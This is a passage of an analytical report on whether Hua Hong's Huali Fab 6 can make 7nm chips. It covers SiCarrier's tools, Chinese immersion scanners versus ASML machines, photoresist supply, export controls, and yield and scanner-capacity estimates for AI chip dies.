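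Accounts disagree on how many of the machines were ready. Liu (2026), in *新凯来将亮相2026湾芯展*, wrote for a Shenzhen news site that all 31 could go into mass production. Two of the Reuters sources said in May 2025 that most were still in development. SiCarrier's own account was closer to theirs. According to All About Industries, the company said that customers were using some of its tools but that not all process steps had reached mass production. Analysts at the broker Bernstein called it "nearly impossible" for such a young company to bring such complex tools to market without rigorous testing.

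The evidence of sales is strongest for measurement tools. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) found that some of SiCarrier's inspection and measurement tools were already commercially successful with leading Chinese fabs. If SiCarrier had a machine ready for Huali in 2025, it was therefore more likely to measure wafers than to etch them.

SiCarrier also had a financial reason to appear more advanced than it was. Two months after the show, it was seeking $2.8 billion from investors, and the Shenzhen government hoped to sell about a quarter of one of SiCarrier's units at a valuation of 80 billion yuan. The unit did not include the lithography business.

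SiCarrier's brochure at the October 2026 Shenzhen show included two new machines, one that checks masks for defects and another that searches wafers for tiny faults with many electron beams at once, according to 东方财富网's *2026湾芯展参展企业数量同比增长66%至上千家 新凯来公开两款新设备* (2026). Staff said SiCarrier had released every product in the brochure, which does not necessarily mean that anyone had bought them. Wang observed in *实探2026湾芯展* (2026) that the stand held small models, much as it had the year before.

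SiCarrier's patents are more relevant to 7nm than the models. Reuters found 92 patents that the company and its parent had filed between October 2022 and March 2025, including some on multiple patterning. A 2023 patent describes how to make 5nm chips with DUV machines, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by TrendForce, though a patented method may not have been proven in a factory. The filings show that SiCarrier's engineers had studied how deposition, etching and exposure fit together, so the company's support for Huali may have included process advice as well as machines.

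#### What "tested in Shenzhen" can mean

According to the Reuters story in Dawn, SiCarrier tested its equipment at "a facility in Shenzhen". The simplest reading is that this was SiCarrier's own laboratory, since the company is based there. Engineers could process sample wafers in such a laboratory, perhaps some from Huali, but could not see how a machine performs among dozens of others on a production line.

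A working fab would be a better place to test the machines, and SiCarrier has connections to some. Its main investor also backs PengXinWei and SwaySure, two Shenzhen chip ventures with links to Huawei, and Huawei reportedly operates chip plants of its own. SiCarrier could have compared its machines with foreign ones on real wafers at any of these. Huali would still have had to qualify SiCarrier's machines at Fab 6, because each fab has its own process.

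Some Chinese foundries have bought SiCarrier's tools to support the self-reliance drive, but three of the Reuters sources described worries that trade secrets could reach Huawei. A supplier's engineers see much of a fab's process when they install and adjust a machine. Hua Hong probably has less reason to worry, at least at 7nm, because it is reportedly developing the process with Huawei.

### What the figures for the domestic share count

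The published figures range from under 5% to over 90%, largely because they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | TechInsights | Chinese wafer-fabrication tools as a share of China's equipment purchases in 2024 |
| about 35% | TrendForce | complete Chinese chipmaking machines, as distinct from parts; year and method not given |
| under 20% and under 5% | TrendForce | Chinese implanters in China's mature and advanced processes |
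| over 90% | Hwatsing | its share of all polishing machines shipped by Chinese makers |
| 7% and 11% | CSET | Chinese companies' share of the world market for deposition and dry etching in 2024 |

The first two figures, 11.3% and 35%, don't establish that the domestic share tripled in two years, because they may not measure the same thing. Li's article gives the 11.3% as a share of purchases. East Money quotes the 35% from the broker CSC Financial without explaining whether it is a share of spending or of machines, or whether it includes packaging and testing equipment. Chinese machines are often cheaper and more common at the simpler steps, so their share of machines could be much higher than their share of spending. The East Money article is also a guide to chip stocks that might rise.

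Even an exact national figure would be a poor guide to Fab 6. Shares of annual purchases leave out the machines a fab already owns, such as those on Fab 6's 28nm and 22nm lines, and a national average includes many fabs that make much simpler chips.

### Hua Hong's agreements with four suppliers

On 12 October 2026, Hua Hong Group signed strategic cooperation agreements with Naura, AMEC, ACM Research Shanghai and Hwatsing at an industry fair in Shanghai. East Money took the agreements as a sign that Hua Hong would adapt its processes to Chinese equipment faster and buy more of it. It didn't report prices, quantities, delivery dates or which fabs would receive the machines.

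The agreements could cover the 7nm line, because the parent group signed them and it controls the listed company and probably also the operator of Fab 6. But East Money describes the four companies as the main Chinese suppliers for mature and specialty processes. Most of Hua Hong's factories use those processes, so the agreements would make sense even without the 7nm project.

SiCarrier was not among the four, but this is only weak evidence against it having a large role at Hua Hong. A company under US restrictions might prefer not to sign anything publicly with a supplier that the US government has linked to Huawei, especially for its most sensitive project.

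At AMEC's 22nd anniversary celebration in August, Bai Peng, the chairman of Hua Hong's listed company, promised more joint research and faster large-scale adoption of Chinese equipment, according to Cailian Press's *华虹宏力白鹏* (2026). Speakers at such events are expected to praise the host, and Bai's company makes chips at 40nm and coarser. Still, joint research goes further than buying finished machines, and what AMEC learns on the older lines could later help it at Fab 6.

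According to East Money, the four agreements cover deposition, etching, cleaning and polishing. Chinese suppliers are strongest in these steps. Hua Hong announced nothing comparable that day for implanters, inspection machines or lithography scanners.

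## Chinese lithography scanners and the case for ASML machines at Huali

Huali probably exposed its early 7nm wafers on scanners from ASML. Chinese immersion scanners exist, but the first reports that anyone was producing them came in July 2026. ASML had installed a suitable machine on a new Huali line eight years earlier. The case is circumstantial, because no one has published a list of the scanners in Fab 6.

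### What an immersion scanner has to do

A scanner lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time. It moves the mask and the wafer in opposite directions so that the strip sweeps over one field, then shifts the wafer to the next field and repeats the sweep, roughly a hundred times per wafer. The lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size, so the mask must move four times as fast as the wafer, and the two must stay synchronised to within a few nanometres.

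The light comes from a laser that fires thousands of pulses per second. The pulses must have almost exactly the same wavelength, because the lens bends each wavelength by a different amount and a mixture would blur the image. The lens also absorbs a little of the light, warms up and changes shape slightly, so the machine has to keep correcting for this. A nozzle holds the film of water in place under the lens while the wafer moves past at high speed. A bubble in the water distorts the pattern, and a stray droplet can ruin a die.

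Good overlay requires all these parts to work together. Warming a 300 mm silicon wafer by a hundredth of a degree widens it by about 8 nm, more than twice the overlay error that IEEE's roadmap allows at 7nm. The scanner therefore measures marks on each wafer and adjusts the image to fit. ASML's machines have two stages, the moving tables that carry the wafers, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. ASML lists an overlay of 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980Fi, one of its current models.

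A fab can try a Chinese etcher at one step and keep its foreign machines everywhere else. It can also try a Chinese scanner on one layer, but that layer must line up with layers from other scanners, and each lens distorts the image slightly differently. The track, which applies and develops the resist, complicates the change further because it has to match the scanner mechanically and thermally, so fabs buy the two together, as James explains. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022, while the Chinese maker Kingsemi had reached only the 28nm class.

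### The parts inside

ASML relies on specialist suppliers for some of the most difficult parts. A Chinese manufacturer has to replace these parts or get the originals.

| Part | Where ASML gets it | Chinese candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary since 2013 | RSLaser |
| Projection lens | Zeiss of Germany, the sole supplier since 1983 | two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
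| Wafer stage | its own design | U-Precision, founded by a Tsinghua University team |

The Chinese candidates come from *②'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부*, an industry survey by the Korean journalist 배 (2026). It is uncertain how many of them contributed to the new immersion scanners. 배 describes RSLaser's participation only as a possibility and found no official statement on U-Precision's. RSLaser has a 193 nm prototype for 65nm and 90nm-class machines, but James considers the prototype generations behind what a 28nm immersion scanner needs.

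The scanners seem to contain foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese machine projects its image through Zeiss lenses. Zeiss says ASML is its only customer for such optics. Other critical parts come from Japan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified these parts, but the laser is an obvious candidate because Japan's Gigaphoton is one of the few companies that make suitable ones.

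Dependence on Zeiss lenses would limit how many scanners China could build. If the lenses came from dismantled ASML machines, for example, each new Chinese scanner would use up an old ASML one. China might be able to build a handful of scanners this way, but not enough for a growing industry.

### SMEE, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, is the oldest of the three main Chinese scanner makers. It has had little success with immersion scanners. SMEE announced a 28nm-capable immersion scanner, the SSA/800, in 2023, but no fab had put it into use by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. State media claimed that the machine was a success but soon deleted the claim. 배 reports that SMEE showed the SSA800 series to the public at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026.

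A government contract from December 2025 gives a better idea of what SMEE can reliably build. For about 110 million yuan ($16 million), SMEE agreed to supply a dry scanner, which works without water, with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, about four times what IEEE's roadmap allows for 7nm.

In November 2026 SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners were Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The figure refers to dry scanners, so it doesn't show what share of the key components in the immersion scanners is Chinese. 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) describes both models on display as dry machines. They use light of 248 nm and 365 nm, and these wavelengths are too long to print the fine layers of a 7nm chip.

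SMEE's dry scanners appear to be in regular use. The company says they have processed more than ten million wafers for leading Chinese makers of logic and memory chips, and are operational more than 92% of the time. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives a figure of more than 97% for an immersion model, though the two companies may not measure this the same way. A 7nm line also has coarse layers that dry scanners can print, so Huali could have SMEE machines in Fab 6 and still depend on ASML for the fine layers.

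Yuliangsheng, a younger Shanghai company, has come closer to a usable immersion scanner. It began in 2022 as part of SiCarrier, the toolmaker that Reuters linked to Huali's research. SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's scanner, codenamed Mount Everest, since September 2025 and hoped to use it in production from 2027. The Financial Times compared the scanner's design with that of ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. Stanciuc reports that Huawei is also testing the scanner on its own production lines.

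Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group is reportedly building immersion scanners for sale. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. It has no website, and Reuters relied on one anonymous source to identify it as the manufacturer. The Straits Times ran the Reuters story as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The source said Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Public records partly support this, since they show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

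A restructuring may explain SMEE's recent focus on dry machines. In 2024 Aishengna reportedly took over immersion technology and gained access to SMEE's patents, while SMEE kept the older types of scanner, according to Digital Citizen's *Shanghai Aishengna Reportedly Leads China's Push Into Domestic DUV Lithography*. Digital Citizen is a minor outlet, and SMEE's display of an immersion scanner in March 2026 seems inconsistent with such a complete split.

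Huawei seems to influence these companies more through money and coordination than through ownership. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei plays "a project management role", according to Stanciuc. 배 found no official confirmation that Huawei or SiCarrier is directly involved in Aishengna's work.

### Deliveries up to December 2026

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported on the Chinese scanners on 27 July 2026. The manufacturer planned to build about five machines in 2026 and about twenty in 2027. Two people familiar with the programme said the first machines would go to SMIC, Hua Hong Semiconductor and the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2026. Five machines is a small number to call "mass production", since ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in the same year.

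It is unclear how many have arrived. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion systems. That would have been the entire output planned for 2026, and a day earlier Reuters had written that deliveries were still to come. Tom's Hardware also said the first machines were still due in August. It mentions an unconfirmed report that Yuliangsheng had delivered three scanners for testing by late 2025, so some of the confusion may come from counting prototypes.

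As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published overlay, speed or yield figures for a Chinese immersion scanner, or to have confirmed a delivery to any Hua Hong company. Even a confirmed delivery might have nothing to do with 7nm, because The Information named the customer as Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, whose fabs make chips at 40nm and coarser. A new scanner would be easier to introduce there than on a 7nm line because the layers need less precise alignment. But reporters often confuse the Hua Hong companies, so The Information's sources may have meant the whole group.

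### What the doubts are about

Reuters' source said the Aishengna machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that making a handful of scanners is different from making ones fit for high-volume production, "where yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" matter. This is the most relevant objection for Huali, because a scanner that prints one good wafer may not print the next thousand as well.

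Other banks looked instead at how much business ASML would lose. Bank of America estimated that ASML would lose only about 2.4% of its sales even if China built all the machines planned for 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*. ASML forecasts sales of 43 to 45 billion euros for 2026, so the loss would be about 1 billion euros, or roughly 50 million for each of twenty scanners. Goldman Sachs also expected a limited short-term effect, because output was small and the yield uncertain. These estimates could be right even if the Chinese scanners worked perfectly, so they are only weak evidence about the machines' quality.

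Park also quotes Jeon Byeong-seo, who heads a South Korean institute that studies the Chinese economy. Jeon said the development had been known since 2023 and that the machines were too far behind ASML's in efficiency and performance to compare.

The most specific forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. James's article gives a range of 2032 to 2038, with a median of 2035, for the arrival of the first viable Chinese 7nm-capable scanner. The "by 2038" in its headline is the latest date in that range.

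AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses two methods, both based on how long ASML took. One adds the time ASML needed for a technology to the date China began working on it. The other finds the ASML machine most similar to China's best current one, then adds the years ASML needed to get from that machine to the target. For example, if a Chinese machine of 2025 matched an ASML model from 2010, and ASML took ten more years to reach the target, China would reach it in 2035. Each method gives an earliest and a latest date, and the forecasters take the midpoint as the median.

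The five machines in the July news still need testing, so they do not meet the forecast's standard of a commercially viable scanner that can make 7nm chips. ChinaTechNews.com nevertheless presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast, which was barely a month old. A stronger objection to the forecast is that China could move faster than ASML did, because ASML had to invent much of its technology, while Chinese engineers can study finished machines, hire people who have worked on them and perhaps reuse their lenses. A fab under export restrictions might also accept a scanner that no other fab would buy.

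ChinaTechNews.com writes that a fab can take months to qualify one of these scanners. China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) cites engineers on social media and forums who expect that doing so without a severe loss of yield will take years. Both could be right, since a machine may pass its first tests long before it works as well as the one it replaces.

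### Photoresist

Even with a domestic scanner, Huali would need foreign photoresist, because Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the immersion type. Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, supply 72.5% of the resist for 193 nm light, according to James. Immersion resist also has to withstand contact with water without leaking chemicals that contaminate the lens.

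The experience of Nata Opto-electronic, a Chinese supplier, shows how slowly this can change. It passed a customer's tests with a 193nm resist in December 2020 and built a line that can make 50 tonnes a year, but was still selling little by 2024. Another company, Xuzhou B&C, says its immersion resists cover 45nm to 28nm processes and can extend to 14nm, but it doesn't claim 7nm. Its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, expects mass production of China's most important advanced resists to take another five years.

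Resist is also harder to stockpile than machines or spare parts, because it usually expires within about a year. If Japan stopped selling it to Huali, Huali would run out of usable resist just as fast with Chinese scanners as with ASML ones.

### The timing argument

| Date | Huali | Chinese immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | ASML scanner installed on a new line | none in regular use |
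| 2025 | 7nm research begins | SMIC starts testing a prototype in September |
| March 2026 | Biren's tape-out reportedly under way | none reported in production |
| July 2026 | no news of the 7nm line | first reports of production |
| End of 2026 | target of a few thousand wafers per month | first deliveries due |

Engineers develop a 7nm process by repeatedly printing test patterns, building spacers on them and measuring the result, so Huali needed access to an immersion scanner from early in its research. It also had to understand that scanner's performance before it could give Biren design rules, because the spacing the rules allow depends partly on the overlay the scanner can achieve. If Biren's tape-out was under way by March 2026, Huali had probably chosen its scanner months earlier, when the only Chinese immersion scanners known to be in fabs were prototypes under test.

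Old news articles make the argument much stronger because they show that Huali already had an ASML machine. In May 2018, Huali installed an ASML NXT:1980Di as the first lithography machine on a new 300 mm line, according to *Huali lifts China's chipmaking capacity* (Shi, 2018). Shi called it the most advanced immersion scanner in the Chinese market at the time.

The line was in a 38.7 billion yuan plant in Shanghai's Kangqiao Industrial Park, which was due to reach 40,000 wafers per month in 2022, according to SHINE's *Shanghai's biggest invested chip plant to start trial output*. The plant was almost certainly Fab 6, although neither article calls it that, because Huali's older plant, Fab 5, had been making chips for years by then and the group's other 300 mm fabs are in Wuxi. A plant of that size would need several immersion scanners, and the others were probably also from ASML.

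The NXT:1980Di is good enough to make 7nm chips. ASML describes it as designed for volume production at advanced nodes and for multiple patterning. TSMC had begun mass production of 7nm chips only a month before Huali's scanner arrived, so TSMC must have used scanners of about the same age.

Heise online also suggested in March 2026, without citing the 2018 installation, that Hua Hong might be using older ASML systems, since Chinese scanners were not yet good enough for 7nm. This is consistent with what is known about SMIC. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's earlier 7nm chips to stockpiled foreign DUV machines rather than Chinese breakthroughs in lithography.

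ASML's refusal to discuss deliveries with Reuters is not evidence for or against its having sold scanners to Huali, since the company would presumably refuse in either case.

### Could Huali have had a prototype?

The timing argument would be weaker if Huali had received a Chinese scanner before production began, which is possible. If the unconfirmed report of three test machines by late 2025 is right, SMIC and Huawei probably had at least one each, and the third could have gone to Hua Hong. Yuliangsheng is in the same city as Fab 6, and Huawei, Hua Hong's reported partner for 7nm, was helping Chinese toolmakers find fabs to test their machines.

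Yuliangsheng is a SiCarrier affiliate, so its scanner might have been among the unidentified machines that SiCarrier tested in Shenzhen in 2025, but that would not show that there was one in Shanghai.

Even with a prototype Chinese scanner on site, Huali would have had good reason to do most of the work on ASML machines. If engineers develop a new process on an unproven scanner, they cannot easily tell whether the process or the machine caused a misplaced line. It makes sense to develop the process on a scanner they trust, then run the same wafers on the prototype for comparison. Huali might have exposed some test wafers on a Chinese scanner this way, but it is unlikely to have relied on one for a customer's chip. A photograph, a customs record or an account from someone who worked on the line could show otherwise.

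If Huali developed part of the process outside Fab 6, for example at SMIC, the conclusion would probably be the same, because SMIC makes its 7nm chips on ASML scanners.

### What ASML may still sell and repair

Export rules limit which scanners Huali could add. Heise gives the limit as an alignment accuracy of 1.5 nm, while ASML's best machines achieve less than 1 nm. Both figures are tighter than the 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980Fi, probably because they apply when the same machine prints both layers, whereas a fab often uses a different machine for each. The Dutch licence requirement of 2023 covered the NXT:2000i and newer models, and the government extended it to the 1980 series in September 2024. Huali could therefore buy more NXT:1980Di scanners without a Dutch licence for six years after its first one arrived.

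ASML can still export scanners that require a licence if the Dutch authorities approve, and China accounted for about 16% of the company's sales in the first half of 2026. But Huali would have to convince those authorities that a new scanner was for 28nm chips, which became harder once Washington had publicly identified Fab 6 as a possible 7nm site. Moving existing scanners from 28nm to 7nm production would be easier, but Huali would then make fewer 28nm chips.

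The machines also need maintenance. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts that are under export control. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would ban both sales and servicing of immersion scanners in China, and it names Hua Hong among the companies covered. A House committee approved the bill in April 2026, but at the end of July the full House had not scheduled a vote. If Huali depends on ASML scanners, as seems likely, the bill is a greater threat to its 7nm line than the April letters, which probably affected machines that are easier to replace.

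Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required Chinese chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Huali could meet that requirement with Chinese etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing machines and still use only ASML scanners. When it gets Chinese immersion scanners, it would most naturally use them first for the upper levels of wiring, which need only one exposure and tolerate larger overlay errors. That would free its ASML machines for the fins, the gates and the finest wires.

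## How efficiently such a line can produce

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a yield for Huali's 7nm line. But outsiders have estimated SMIC's yield several times, and a rough calculation based on defects and scanner time can indicate what a line of Huali's planned size could produce.

### Estimates of SMIC's yield

The newest assessments give no yield percentage. In March 2026 the Reuters story in Dawn cited unnamed analysts who thought SMIC's 7nm yields were still weak. A day later, in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepted that SMIC's N+3 process works for phone processors but predicted low yields for AI chips, whose dies are much larger. It based that prediction on the limits of DUV lithography and the newness of the process, not on a measured yield.

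Epoch AI used a yield of 70% in 2026 for an older Kirin phone processor, but only as an assumption in a worked example.

The yield estimates for AI chips date from 2025. Morgan Stanley put SMIC's yield at about 30%, mostly for Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to 莊 of the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relied on a snippet of the bank's report that a social media user posted. Mizuho, another bank, also estimated about 30%, as Wccftech reported separately. The two estimates may not be independent, because analysts at different banks often talk to the same people in the industry.

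The Financial Times had reported a higher figure in February 2025. Its industry sources said the yield of the Ascend 910C had reached nearly 40% and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, according to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has given different assessments of SMIC's 7nm yields, possibly because it was discussing different chips. In 2023 it rejected claims that the yield was only 10% and called the yields good. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), published by the same firm, called them poor. The earlier article was about the process behind a phone processor, while the later one was mainly about Ascend chips, which are several times larger.

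### Why the estimates disagree

Die size explains much of the disagreement. A speck of dust that ruins one die does the same damage whether the die is large or small, but a wafer holds fewer large dies, so each speck wastes more silicon. If fatal defects land at random, the yield is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The result is the probability that a die has no fatal defect at all.

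The formula converts each chip's yield into an implied defect density, so yields for different chips can be compared. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's figure of about 665 mm² for the area of each of the 910C's two processor dies. The 910B has one such die.

| Source of the figure | Chip and die area | Yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 (assumption) | Kirin 9020, 137 mm² | 70% | 0.26 |
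| Morgan Stanley and Mizuho, 2025 | Ascend 910 series, 665 mm² | 30% | 0.18 |
| Financial Times, 2025 | Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | nearly 40% | 0.14 |
| Claim that SemiAnalysis rejected, 2023 | Kirin 9000S, 107 mm² | 10% | 2.2 |

The 70% figure is the highest yield, but it implies more defects per square centimetre than the banks' 30%, which is for a larger die. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the density implied by the 70% figure, a 665 mm² die would yield only 18%. A process that yields 30% on that die would yield 78% on the Kirin. The 10% claim is the outlier, since it implies more than ten times as many defects as the banks' estimate.

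Cutress (2020) wrote in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* that a defect density below 0.5 per square centimetre is usually good. Three of the four figures are well below that. But at 0.5, fewer than 4% of 665 mm² dies would work, so a process that is good enough for phone chips can still yield far too few large AI chips.

The estimates may also measure different things. The 910C combines two dies in one package, and the reported 40% could be the yield for each die or for the finished product. If Huawei paired dies without testing them first, a 40% yield for the pair would require a yield of about 63% for each die. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, so a yield for the finished product could combine results from two foundries.

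The definition of a working chip also varies. An AI processor contains many copies of the same core, so a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip as a slower model. The number of chips that pass also depends on the required speed. Ahmad and Wagner report that two of the Kirin 9030's three types of processor core could not hold their rated maximum frequency. If Huawei had required them to, fewer chips would have passed, even with no change in the fab.

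The formula also usually underestimates the yield of large dies somewhat, because real defects tend to cluster and some of them hit dies that have already failed. Given these uncertainties, 0.15 to 0.25 defects per square centimetre is a reasonable guess for SMIC's 7nm process in 2025. Huali's line is newer and could easily have a higher defect density.

### How extra steps cost yield, time and money

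Multiple exposures raise the defect rate, as heise online notes, because each one sends the wafer through several machines again. If each pass added 0.005 fatal defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, forty passes would add 0.2 and 30% of 600 mm² dies would work. Thirty passes would add 0.15, and 41% of the dies would work.

The extra passes also keep each wafer in the fab longer, which ties up more money and makes engineers wait longer to learn whether a process change worked. The fab needs more machines for the same monthly output, and it must pay for them whether or not the dies work.

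Alignment errors add to the losses, and they can accumulate. If two exposures are each aligned to the same layer below and their errors are independent, the typical error between them is about 1.4 times the error of each one. At the 1.5 nm limit that heise reports for scanners sold to China, the error between the two patterns is about 2.1 nm, compared with 1.4 nm for a scanner with a 1 nm error. ASML lists 2.5 nm for one of its current immersion models, which gives about 3.5 nm, just under the 3.6 nm that IEEE's roadmap allows for 7nm.

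If engineers catch a bad alignment before the etch, they can strip the resist and expose the wafer again. This saves the wafer but uses more scanner time. After the etch, the error is permanent. Misalignment also tends to be worse near the edge of the wafer, where it can ruin a whole ring of dies. The yield formula covers only random defects, so misalignment lowers the yield further. If it ruined a tenth of the dies, a yield of 30% would fall to 27%.

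Huali could limit these problems by choosing an easier version of the process. SMIC's N+2 can make its lowest wires with double patterning, while N+3 needs quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner say quadruple patterning raises the number of masks, the cost and the sensitivity to overlay errors. A new line would probably produce more working chips with N+2, though they would be less dense.

### An illustration with 3,000 wafers a month

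The following example assumes production of 3,000 wafers per month, the low end of Huali's reported plan, and a 600 mm² AI die, about 90 of which fit on a 300 mm wafer. The defect densities are illustrative.

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Good dies per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 49 | 148,000 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 27 | 81,000 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 15 | 45,000 |

Morgan Stanley counted 78 Ascend 910B dies per wafer, which at a 30% yield gives about 23 good ones. The middle row is therefore close to the published estimates for SMIC.

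At 81,000 good dies per month, the line would make 972,000 in a full year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Huawei's figure allows for failed dies but includes dies from inventory. The first phase of Huali's line, if fully used, could thus add about 60% of that number in a year.

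Huawei's latest Ascend chips use two processor dies each, and Epoch AI assumes in one calculation that 80% of packages work. On those assumptions, 81,000 dies a month would make about 32,000 finished chips a month, or 390,000 a year. That is roughly a quarter of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It is also less than the 500,000 AI chips that the designer Cambricon was targeting for that year, according to Tom's Hardware.

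Chinese demand is large enough to absorb the line's output. IEEE ComSoc cites an estimate that Nvidia sold a million H20 chips, which it designed for China, in 2024. But the line would add very little to the world's supply of computing power. If each chip matched Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which Epoch AI rates at about half of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, a year's output would equal some 200,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for 2026 equals about 23 million H100s.

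The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could limit the line's output before yield does. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese-made HBM available to Huawei in 2026 is enough for only about 240,000 chips, and Huali's line alone could make more processors than that.

#### Smaller dies

A designer can raise a low yield by dividing the processor into smaller dies. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 400 mm² dies would yield 45%, or about 64 good dies per wafer. Their total area would be almost 60% greater than that of the 27 good dies of 600 mm².

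Huawei similarly went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, since Huawei could no longer count on TSMC for so many of the dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also considers smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for China to offset the limits of its processes. The drawbacks are that signals between dies travel farther and a packaging fault wastes several good dies at once.

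Epoch AI attributes the Ascend 950 to SMIC's N+3 process and reports that one version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. This is evidence against TechInsights' earlier conclusion that N+3 would not be viable for AI chips. SMIC may still be losing many of the dies, but Huawei evidently considers the rest worth using.

### How many scanners the line needs

An immersion scanner's monthly output depends on its speed, how much of the month it runs and how many exposures each wafer needs. For example, a scanner that exposed 250 wafers an hour and ran for 80% of a 720-hour month would make 144,000 exposures. If each wafer needed 40 immersion exposures, that would be enough for 3,600 wafers. A scanner that exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 60% of the time could process only 1,080.

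Uptime is the easiest assumption to check. The faster scanner would process almost 4,400 wafers per month at the 97% uptime that ASML gives for the NXT:1980Di, and the slower one would process about 1,650 at the 92% that SMEE claims for its dry scanners. But an available machine may still be waiting for wafers, running tests or repeating a bad exposure, so 80% is probably closer to normal use.

Forty exposures is plausible for a process like SMIC's N+3. Quadruple patterning with two cut masks takes three exposures, so the fins and the lowest wires together need about six. The gates and the next three levels of wiring take at least two each, and the three levels above them take one each, which brings the total for the lines to 17. The contacts and connecting holes between these levels are very close together and often need several masks per level, so they could account for most of the remaining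 23. This is a rough count from published dimensions, and the real number could easily be ten higher or lower.

Huali's first target of a few thousand wafers therefore requires few scanners. One or two good ASML machines, or three to five of the slower kind, would be enough for 3,000 to 5,000 wafers per month. Huali would also want a spare, because a breakdown of its only scanner would stop the line. If the plant from 2018 has several immersion scanners, as seems likely, Huali could have started without buying more.

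A small line has an advantage in overlay. With one or two scanners, Huali can easily send each wafer back to the same machine, which avoids mismatches between lenses. This becomes harder to schedule as the line grows.

Making the extra 80,000 wafers per month in the national plan that TrendForce summarised would take far more machines, about 22 of the faster scanners or 74 of the slower ones. The roughly 20 Chinese immersion scanners planned for 2027 would support only about 22,000 wafers per month at the slower rate, even if all of them could print 7nm layers.

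### Whether a low-yield line is worth running

#### What a die costs

The published cost figures are of little use. 莊 reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that a 910B costs SMIC about 50,000 yuan (about $7,400) and a 910C about 110,000 yuan. At 23 good dies per wafer, the 910B figure implies a cost of more than a million yuan per wafer. The bank expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers per month in 2025, which would have cost about $14 billion for the year, but SMIC's entire revenue that year was $9.3 billion. The figures look more like prices for finished chips. The same article gives SMIC's expected AI chip revenue for 2025 as 58.5 million yuan, or about 30 yuan per good die, so at least one of the units must be wrong.

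TSMC's dies are a better starting point. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC. If both figures cover the same wafers, each die cost about $170.

A die from a new Chinese line could cost five times as much, or $850, if the wafers cost 50% more and the yield were 17% instead of 55%. Two dies would then cost $1,700, or about $2,100 after packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, so even at this low yield the processor dies would account for only about a tenth of the price. The rest has to cover the memory, packaging and the designer's profit.

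This supports heise's point that cost matters less for AI accelerators than for phone processors, but it doesn't show that Huali would make money. Customers bear the cost of bad dies if they pay per wafer, but Huali bears it if they pay only for good dies, as a customer might demand from an unproven line.

#### Subsidies and scarcity

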